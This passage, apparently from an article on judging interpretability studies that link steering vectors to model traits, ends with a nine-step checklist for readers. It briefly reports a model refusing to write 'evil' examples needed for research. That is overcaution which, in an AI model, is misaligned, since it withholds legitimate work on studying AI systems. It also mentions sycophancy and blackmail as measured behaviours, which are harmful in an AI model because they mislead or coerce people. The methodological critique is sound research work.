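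In experiments on two models, adding a random perpendicular direction to v changed the measured trait by less than 0.2 standard deviations on average. Two methods of extracting a sentiment direction from Llama gave vectors that pointed in largely opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.54) but had nearly equal effects. Both vectors may work, or neither may do much, so the comparison is convincing only if each vector clearly changes the output relative to no steering.

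Steering is also least informative about what models do by default. Zeng and colleagues found that it mainly strengthened traits that models rarely show, such as exaggeration and sycophancy, and hardly changed traits that were already prominent. This is partly because of the scale, since the researchers steered only upward and a trait that scores 95 out of 100 can't rise by another ten points. But released models differ mainly in their defaults, and an experiment that adds a rare trait doesn't explain those differences.

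A failed attempt to find a feature doesn't rule it out. One of the two models refused to write the "evil" examples needed to extract a direction for that trait, but a direction extracted from a fine-tuned variant worked in the original model.

### A checklist for readers

The order matters, because the first two steps determine how much the later evidence can support.

1. **Identify the claim.** It may concern one model, fine-tuned copies of one model, or language models in general. An experiment on Claude can establish the first but not the last.
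2. **Count the independent units for that claim.** For a claim about models in general, count related models as one family and ignore the number of prompts, saved versions and repeated runs. Recalculate the interval with that number.
3. **Find out how large the search was.** Include features, layers and ways of calculating the score. If the reported correlation comes from the models used in the search, treat it as a lead to follow up.
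4. **Look for a test with everything fixed in advance.** New prompts are the easiest test, new training data are harder, and a separately built model is the hardest. Note whether the researchers recalibrated anything first.
5. **Check the behavior score.** Look for human ratings, a second judge, a measure of coherence, and bad behavior that the definition leaves out.
6. **Look for the right comparison.** Random directions and random networks show what the method finds when there is nothing to find. Harmless fine-tuning on the same questions shows what any training would change.
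7. **Ask where the variation came from.** If researchers induced the trait, compare the spread of the feature with its spread among ordinary models before expecting a similar correlation there.
8. **Examine the steering.** It should work in both directions, at strengths the model reaches on its own, and better than other directions of the same length. Check what else it changed: adding "calm" reduced blackmail but increased sycophancy.
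9. **Look for other causes.** If the researchers did not test whether the behavior depends on the feature under normal conditions, the feature is a possible cause of the behavior, not necessarily the usual one.
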